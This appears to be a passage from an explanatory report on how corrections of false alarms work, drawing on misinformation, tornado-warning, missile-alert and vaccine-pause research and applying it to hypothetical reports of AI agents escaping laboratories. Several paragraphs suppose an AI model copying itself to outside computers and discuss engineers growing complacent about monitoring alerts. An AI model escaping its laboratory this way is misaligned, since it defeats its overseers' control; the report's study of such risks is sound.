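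### The warehouse fire

Even people who read and remember a correction may go on using the false information when they reason about the event. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. To demonstrate it, Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave American students a story about a warehouse fire as a series of short messages. The students read that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later read that the closet had been empty. When they then answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the toxic fumes, many still blamed the paint and gas. They did so about as often when the correction came right after the false information as when it came later in the story.

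A year earlier, in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) had tested whether a different explanation of the fire would help. They divided 81 students into four groups. For each student, they counted how many answers fitted the paint-and-gas explanation and how often the student mentioned the paint and gas as if they had been there.

| What the students read | Answers that fitted the paint-and-gas explanation | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
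|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, with no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a statement that the closet was empty | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then the same statement and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| An empty closet from the start, and evidence of arson | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The bare denial made almost no difference, although 95 percent of the students who received it remembered it. An empty closet does not explain explosions and toxic fumes, so students who had nothing else to blame returned to the paint and gas. Petrol-soaked rags, found in suspicious circumstances, offered another cause. A second experiment supports this interpretation. When the messages placed the paint and gas in a shop across the street, most students remembered them but rarely used them to explain the fire. A false detail therefore seems to persist because it explains something, not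 just because people remember it. Entman's argument about framing also implies that a rival explanation should correct a false belief better than scattered facts.

Students who read the arson evidence still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as the others did, so the evidence did not remove the false detail completely. The effect also depends on the question. When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what had caused the fire, only 13 percent of the students in the experiment with the shop blamed the paint and gas. Someone might tell a pollster that an AI agent never escaped, but still think of the escape when asked why a laboratory needs inspectors.

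These were small experiments on students, and later results are weaker. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, gave 44 people a French translation of the story and asked them to divide 60 points among possible answers to six questions. People who had read the false detail and its correction gave an average of 21.7 points to answers based on the false detail. People who had never read the detail gave those answers 15.8 points, so much of its apparent influence was probably ordinary guessing. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the difference in the original experiment. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

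How often people keep relying on a corrected claim also depends on the story. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, 65 percent of people who read a plain correction to the warehouse story acknowledged it but still referred to the false cause, compared with 22 percent for a story about a van crash. The warehouse story, the best-known demonstration of this effect, may therefore exaggerate how strong it usually is.

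### How well corrections work on average

*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of false information. The remaining effect was small, a correlation of .05, or roughly 0.1 standard deviations. At that size, a person who had read a false claim and its correction would hold a more mistaken view than a person who had read neither about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the correction had worked perfectly. The result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

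Walter and Tukachinsky found corrections less effective than that average when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction was delayed. All three conditions are common after an AI incident, and all three applied to the Air Force drone story. In the warehouse experiment, the "late" correction came only a few messages after the false claim, while a newspaper's may come days later, so the experiment's results don't necessarily contradict the finding about delay.

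Researchers have disagreed about whether corrections of false scientific claims work, a category that would include most AI incidents. Chan and Albarracín (2023) reported in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) replied in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this result came from combining two measurements. The correction effect compares people who read a false claim and its correction with people who read only the claim. The persistence effect compares the corrected people with people who never read the claim.

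Chan and Albarracín averaged the correction effect with the persistence effect, which they counted as negative. Suppose people who never saw a false claim rate it 2 out of 10 for accuracy, people who saw it rate it 6, and people who also saw a correction rate it 4. The correction effect (6 minus 4) and the persistence effect (4 minus 2) are both 2 points, so the average is zero even though the correction removed half of the increase in belief. Chan and Albarracín's *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) defends the method as a measure of whether corrections fully succeed, but reports the correction effect alone as 0.39 standard deviations. This is a moderate benefit, and perhaps an overestimate, because they also found signs that researchers avoid publishing studies in which corrections fail.

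*Fact-Checking* (2020), a meta-analysis of research on political claims, found that fact-checks had an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations, but weaker effects when they refuted only part of a claim. Corrections about AI incidents often have to do that, as with Irregular's accurate statement that there had been no sandbox escape. *How to Unring the Bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found that real-world misinformation was harder to correct than stories researchers had made up, so experiments like the one with the warehouse may overstate how well corrections work.

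*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a conspiracy theory with a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. In one group, the model argued that the theory was true. The researchers then told these participants that the model had misled them, and another copy rebutted every false claim the first had made. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. The experiment concerned conspiracy theories, not AI accidents, and hardly any newspaper reader receives a personal, point-by-point rebuttal minutes after reading a false story. Still, the result is evidence that people can give up a belief they have recently acquired.

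Journalists sometimes hesitate to publish a correction for fear that it will strengthen the false belief, an outcome researchers call a backfire effect. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. Later researchers mostly failed to find such effects. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023), which Nyhan co-authored, calls them extremely rare. An editor who withholds a correction for this reason is very probably making a mistake.

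People can accept a correction and still keep the attitude that the false claim gave them. Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found this in three experiments with negative political information, even when the correction came immediately. In her dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), she distinguishes two ways this can happen. The false claim may leave a bad feeling that the correction does not fully remove. Or people may reason that because somebody made the claim, other bad things about the politician are more likely to be true, even though this one was false. A reader might similarly accept that an AI agent never escaped but still distrust the laboratory, and so continue to support stricter rules for it.

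### What happens to trust in the outlet

Freitag and colleagues tested what a news organisation gains and loses by admitting a mistake. They showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State group. Among people who saw no correction, 63.3 percent believed the claim, compared with 53.2 percent of those who saw a tweet from an outsider questioning the story and 19.0 percent of those who saw the CBC retract it.

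The retraction also reduced trust in the CBC, but only by 0.11 points on a four-point scale. In standard deviations, the gain in accuracy was more than seven times as large as the loss of trust. Trust fell slightly after the outsider's tweet as well, so the CBC would not have fully protected its reputation by saying nothing. The two tweets are not entirely comparable, because the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short while the outsider only asked questions. Most Americans have no strong opinion of the CBC, so a well-known American outlet might lose more or less trust.

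Corrections may also lower trust in journalism. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* describes two experiments with 1,472 people in Chile. Political fact-checks reduced false beliefs but made people trust the news less and see it as more biased, especially when the fact-check contradicted a claim that suited their politics. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* covers research that found people trusted journalists who corrected a claim less than those who confirmed one. The researchers suggested giving more detail and avoiding attention-grabbing "debunking" language, but had not yet tested whether this would help.

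Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, which is consistent with the CBC's success. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports an experiment in which people were more likely to believe a correction if its source seemed expert and honest. An AI laboratory that denies an escape has the expertise, but readers have reason to doubt its honesty about its own failures. If outside investigators find that no escape happened, a retraction by the newspaper that reported it should therefore persuade more people than the laboratory's denial.

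### How many people still believe the alarm

The share of believers who change their minds after a correction is the share who see it multiplied by the share of those it persuades. Suppose 1,000 people read a false newspaper report that an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory, and 600 believe it. If 20 percent of the believers (120 people) see the newspaper's correction and it persuades 70 percent of those, 84 people change their minds and 516 still believe the report. In general, if *B* people believe a false report, a share *r* of them see the correction, and it persuades a share *p* of those, then *B*(1 − *rp*) people still believe the report.

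The table's figures are invented, but its two lower rates of persuasion are close to what Freitag and colleagues found. The CBC's retraction reduced the number of believers by about 70 percent, and the outsider's tweet by about 16 percent.

| Believers who see the correction | Those persuaded by it | Still believe the alarm, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 582 |
| 20% | 70% | 516 |
| 20% | 100% | 480 |
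| 60% | 15% | 546 |
| 60% | 70% | 348 |

If only 20 percent of 600 believers see a correction, 480 stay mistaken even if it persuades everyone who sees it. A correction that reaches 60 percent and persuades 70 percent of those it reaches would leave 348 mistaken. Reaching more people does little good if the correction doesn't persuade them, as the fourth row shows.

The calculation assumes that believers are as likely as anyone else to see the correction. They may be less likely to, because people who doubted the story have more reason to check it. If 200 of the 1,000 readers saw the correction but only 60 of them had believed the story, the correction would change 42 minds. The table also counts all readers equally, but the chair of a legislative committee missing the correction could affect a bill more than hundreds of other readers missing it.

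### Wording a correction

Suppose the newspaper in this example had reported that the agent escaped from a company called Alder Labs. It might publish a notice like this:

> Correction: An earlier version of this article incorrectly stated that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment at Alder Labs. The company denies this. We regret the error.

This is the equivalent of telling the students that the closet was empty. Readers know that something alarmed an employee at Alder Labs, and the notice gives them no other explanation for it. It also relies on the company's word. A better version would be:

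> No AI agent escaped from Alder Labs on 3 March, although we reported that one had. The log entry that alarmed an employee came from a practice simulation. Outside engineers checked the company's network records and found no copy of the agent on any other computer. They also found that Alder Labs had no alarm to detect a real escape, and the company has promised to install one. We published our story before anyone had checked the log.

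The second sentence is the most important because it gives an explanation for the log entry that doesn't involve an escape. In the notice, the newspaper that made the mistake also names the people who checked and admits how the mistake happened. It mentions the false claim only once. Laurent and colleagues describe an earlier replication of the warehouse experiment in which some people read only that a closet "reportedly" containing paint and gas was empty. They blamed the paint and gas as often as people who had read the original claim. The denial itself may have given them the idea. A notice has to identify what it corrects, but repeating the claim in the headline and every paragraph could introduce it to people who had never heard it.

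Mentioning the missing alarm makes the correction notice less reassuring, so a newspaper might be tempted to leave it out. But readers who learned of it later would have good reason to distrust the first correction, as they would Anthropic's first account of its models' behaviour. They may also want a rule requiring such alarms, which would address a real problem rather than an imaginary escape.

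If nobody yet knows what caused the log entry, the newspaper should say so rather than guess. The students in the warehouse study accepted arson because it fitted the story, and they would probably have accepted a wrong explanation that fitted equally well. An interim notice could state what investigators have ruled out, what they are still checking and when they expect to finish.

The newspaper also has to get the notice to the people who read the original story. It could change the online headline, put the notice at the top of the article and send it to everyone who received the first alert. It could also prepare readers by stating prominently in the first story that nobody has checked the log, but that would probably help only a little. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who received a detailed explanation of the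 continued influence effect relied less on discredited information, but they did not stop relying on it.

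## Studies of trust and caution after false alarms

A reader who accepts that an AI agent never escaped may ignore the next report of an escape, remain uneasy, or trust the laboratory more because it checked. Researchers have looked for these reactions after tornado warnings, a mistaken missile alert and pauses in vaccination. Some studies found that people take less care where false alarms are common, but others found no such effect. After a single false alarm, people seem to lose trust mostly in the product or type of warning involved, not in the whole system.

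### Tornado warnings

The false-alarm effect, or cry-wolf effect, is a tendency to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms. Even an honest and competent forecaster can issue mostly false warnings. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, give a national false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false, of 74 percent over five years.

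Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Using a statistical model that controlled for other differences between the tornadoes, they estimated 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. They also calculated that a fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

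These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people had ignored warnings, without observing what anyone did after one. Terrain or weather that makes tornadoes hard to forecast might also make them hard for residents to see coming, and a statistical model might not account for this.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned residents of 17 counties within a month of a tornado or tornado warning there, and completed 804 interviews. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The estimates imply that each 10-percentage-point increase in the false-alarm ratio reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18 percent, and the odds of taking shelter, compared with doing nothing, by about 39 percent.

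But most of these people had not noticed the false alarms. On a scale where 1 meant "never" and 10 "all the time", 65 percent rated the frequency of local false alarms at 1 or 2, although most of the counties had false-alarm ratios above 50 percent. Nobody officially tells residents that a warning was false. In the main analysis, a county's actual ratio did not predict how frequent people thought false alarms were, and their impressions did not predict what they did. These results are hard to reconcile with the fable, in which the villagers stay at home because they remember the earlier alarms.

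The sample was also weak. Only 11 percent of the households responded, and two-thirds of the 804 people interviewed were women. They all lived in just 17 counties, which differ in many ways besides their false alarms. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result.

Later work suggests otherwise. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were frequent were more likely to do so. Demuth, Lazrus and Morss cite a 2016 study by Lindell and colleagues that found no effect of false alarms on people's intentions to shelter.

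The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. People who tell a researcher they would take shelter from a tornado may not do so when the siren sounds, in which case studies of intentions would miss an effect that appears in casualties. A cry-wolf effect may exist for tornadoes, but nobody has shown how it works.

### A laboratory test with frozen roads

In an experiment, researchers can set the number of false alarms themselves. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. LeClerc's dissertation on the experiment, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), analysed the decisions of 354 students over 60 simulated nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. All but a control group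 received advice from a computer program, and afterwards everyone saw whether it had frozen.

LeClerc varied how cautious the program was. For some students it advised salting whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 10 percent, and for others the threshold was 20, 30 or 40 percent.

| Chance of a freeze at which the program advised salting | Warnings in 60 nights | False warnings | Freezes with no warning | Average trust (1 to 6) |
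|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 |

Trust rose as false warnings became rarer, though by less than half a point on a six-point scale. Students followed the advice most closely at the two middle thresholds. They followed it less at the 40 percent threshold, perhaps because the program had failed to warn them of 11 of the 18 freezes. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent, a realistic reform for a weather service, did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

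Showing students the probability of a freeze worked better. At the 20 percent setting, students who also saw this probability each night followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Their trust was also higher, at 2.83 compared with 2.42, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The costs in this experiment explain why a good warning system produces so many false alarms. At a 20 percent chance of a freeze, leaving the roads unsalted costs an average of 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000, the same as the price of the salt. So the best policy is to salt at 20 percent or above. The program followed this policy, and 64 percent of its warnings were false alarms. Counting only those would make the program look incompetent, and the students seem to have judged it in a similar way, since they trusted it slightly more at 40 percent, where following its advice would have cost them the most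 money.

### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, at 8:07 a.m., phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and the words "This is not a drill." An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken a drill for a real attack. The agency sent a correction to phones, televisions and radios 38 minutes after the alert. This was a false alarm in the strict sense, and everyone in Hawaii could soon see that no missile had landed.

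The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver used Twitter to study how long the fear lasted. According to UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert*, they analysed 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii, from six weeks before the alert until 18 days after it. They measured anxiety by counting words such as "afraid" and "worried". During the 38-minute alert, expressed anxiety rose by 3.4 percent every 15 minutes. Warren (2019), in *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert*, reports that the daily share of tweets with anxious words rose from about 3 percent before the alert to about 8 percent that day. It took two days to settle.

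Recovery differed unexpectedly between groups. People who had used no anxious words in the six weeks before the alert took 41 hours to level off, and then still used more of them than before. People who had used some took 23 hours. A small group who had used many anxious words before the alert used fewer afterwards. Jones and Silver suggest that the most anxious may have gained perspective from the threat of something far worse. But part of this pattern would probably have appeared without any alert, because people who had used no anxious words could only use more, and people who had had an unusually bad six weeks were likely to improve.

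Word counts are also a rough measure of fear. Someone who tweets "I was so worried this morning" may already be calm, yet the tweet still adds to the total. The study is good evidence that the alert stayed on people's minds for a day or two, but much weaker evidence of lasting distress.

Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, read 14,530 original tweets from the 38 minutes before the alert was corrected and the 38 minutes after. Before the correction, people tried to understand the alert, check it and pass it on. Blame and mistrust of the authorities emerged as themes only after it, as people asked how anyone could send such a message by accident, why it had taken so long to withdraw, and how they could believe the next one.

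That mistrust may have been fairly specific. University of Georgia's *Don't panic* describes a survey of residents by Sarah DeYoung and colleagues. Some no longer trusted local government to handle an emergency, but respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a missile warning. They may have trusted tsunami warnings more before the alert too, since tsunamis do reach Hawaii. The survey was taken only afterwards, so it cannot show whether they did.

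### The vaccine pauses of 2021

In March 2021, most European governments suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. In April, American health agencies did the same with Johnson & Johnson's. Investigators confirmed that both vaccines carried a very rare risk of dangerous clots, so neither case was a pure false alarm. Instead, they show the effect of a pause and reassurance. A similar AI case would be a laboratory stopping work, investigating and reporting a real but small problem.

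The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, announced on 18 March that the AstraZeneca vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Within hours, 15 of the 18 governments that had suspended the vaccine brought it back. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden happened to be running an online survey in and around Luxembourg at the time. In *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (2022), they compared people who answered just before the announcement with people who answered just after. They estimated that willingness to get vaccinated, with any vaccine, rose from about 33 percent to 82 percent.

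A jump of nearly 50 points in an evening is hard to believe. The plausible range is 21 to 83 points, and even 21 would be a strong response to an official finding. The main estimate depends on only 128 people who answered close enough to the announcement, all recruited through social media and local websites. It also combines the effects of the EMA's statement and the governments' decisions to resume, so we can't tell from it what the statement would have done alone.

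Surveys in the Netherlands found much smaller changes. De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, collected 2,628 responses shortly before the Dutch suspension and after vaccinations had resumed. General intentions to get vaccinated had not changed significantly, and trust in the government's campaign had fallen by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Both studies could be right, because the Dutch surveys would have missed a collapse in willingness during the suspension if willingness recovered when it ended.

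Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared vaccine uptake in 19 European countries that paused the vaccine with uptake in 9 that did not. After the pause, the share of adults with a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was about half a percentage point lower in the countries that had paused, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. However, people in the other nine countries had also heard about the blood clots and the pauses, so the comparison may miss a drop in uptake common to both groups. Jain and Lorgelly also left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine, so their result applies only to pauses that ended in reassurance.

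Polling cited in *‘Erring on the side of rare events’?* shows that confidence in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine fell from 52 to 37 percent in the United States. SurveyMonkey's *Poll* reports that among women aged 18 to 48 who were willing to get vaccinated, the share who would accept this vaccine fell from 46 to 17 percent in a week. But the authorities were advising against its use for most of the second week, so some of the women who declined it were simply following official advice.

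Confidence in vaccination as a whole held up better. PolitiFact reported that about 20 percent of Americans in the Axios/Ipsos poll were "not at all likely" to get vaccinated, little changed since January. People could refuse one vaccine and take another, which probably protected the wider campaign.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, surveyed 56,193 unvaccinated Americans before, during and after the pause. The hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. But the group was changing, because willing people left it when they got vaccinated. If 60 of 100 unvaccinated people are hesitant and 10 of the willing ones get vaccinated, the hesitant share rises from 60 to 67 percent without anyone changing their mind. The trend is therefore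 poor evidence that the pause frightened people or that its reassuring outcome calmed them.

There is some evidence that people gave the authorities credit for checking. Axios (2021) reported that 91 percent of Americans knew of the pause, and 88 percent of those called it responsible. But people can approve of a decision without trusting the institution more because of it. When Salmon and colleagues asked about trust in the safety monitoring, the answers were mixed and depended on how much people already trusted the health authorities, so a pause may mainly reassure those who already trust them.

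### Precautions as a signal

A precaution can also worry people who had not been worried before. Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz tested this in two experiments on the electromagnetic fields of mobile phones and their masts, reported in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (2005). Participants read a short text about the fields, which for some of them also described precautions that authorities could take, such as stricter exposure limits. Those who read about the precautions tended to see the risk as greater, and their trust in the protection of public health did not rise, although officials usually expect such measures to reassure the public.

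This makes sense if people treat a precaution as evidence of what the authorities privately believe. A parent who hears that the council is moving a phone mast away from a school may reason that it wouldn't spend the money without good cause. People may draw the same inference from the policy of prudent avoidance for power lines.

The effect has not proved very reliable. Wiedemann and colleagues later ran a larger version of the study in nine countries, published in 2013 as *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings*. Results varied by country, and only some supported the idea that precautions raise concern, but the study found no evidence that precautions lower it. An organisation should therefore take precautions to reduce risk, and not count on them to calm anyone.

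Participants in these experiments read only that authorities were taking precautions against an uncertain danger, whereas a laboratory's pause normally ends with a finding. Announcing that finding could lower any concern raised by the announcement of the pause, as may have happened in Luxembourg. An experiment that stopped after the first announcement would miss this decline.

### When an AI laboratory pauses and finds little

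Suppose an AI laboratory stops training a model because an employee suspects that the model has copied itself to outside computers, then announces two weeks later that it found one misplaced file and no harm. The vaccine pauses are the closest parallel, but a regulator that earned nothing from sales cleared AstraZeneca's vaccine. OpenAI decided for itself when to pause its training in 2026 and when to resume. The recovery in Luxembourg is therefore reasonable evidence of what a trusted outside investigator might achieve, but very little evidence about a company that investigates itself.

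The public also cannot observe the outcome of an AI incident. People in Hawaii knew within the hour that no missile had landed, and LeClerc's students saw the temperature every night. Someone who reads that a model did not escape has only the announcement as evidence, so she cannot tell a false alarm from a well-hidden accident. A cry-wolf effect depends on people learning that the alarm was false, so the public may not become complacent in the same way. Readers who trust the laboratory might relax after several such announcements, while those who distrust it might become more suspicious each time.

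Conditions inside AI laboratories are much closer to those of the experiment. Engineers who monitor AI agents receive many alerts, examine the logs and learn which alerts were false. LeClerc cites earlier research in which people responded more slowly to alarms that were usually wrong. The cry-wolf effect is therefore more likely among these engineers than among newspaper readers. It could also do more damage, because an engineer who dismisses a real alert may be the only person able to stop the agent. Officials who receive incident reports under the new state laws could develop the same habit if most reports turn out to be trivial. LeClerc also cites a study that associated tolerance of false alarms with being able to recognise their cause, which is a good reason to tell engineers and officials what set off each alert.

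The calculation for salting roads also applies to pausing AI training. If a two-week pause costs a laboratory $10 million and would prevent an escape costing $1 billion, the pause is worth it whenever the chance of an escape is above 1 percent. A laboratory that followed this rule would find nothing in most of its pauses, and that record would not show that it was too cautious. But the chance of an escape is hard to estimate. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of earlier nights, while nobody has a comparable record for AI escapes. Publishing a probability helped LeClerc's students because it came from a tested forecasting system. A laboratory's guess would deserve less trust, particularly if a low number allowed it to continue training.

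The tornado and vaccine studies mostly concern what people do to protect themselves. Newspaper readers can't take shelter from an escaped AI agent, and refusing to use one company's chatbot would not protect them from its agents. They can support or oppose a rule, but none of these studies measured that. Americans who called the Johnson & Johnson pause responsible might want a law that compels AI laboratories to pause in similar circumstances, or they might conclude that the people in charge were already careful enough.
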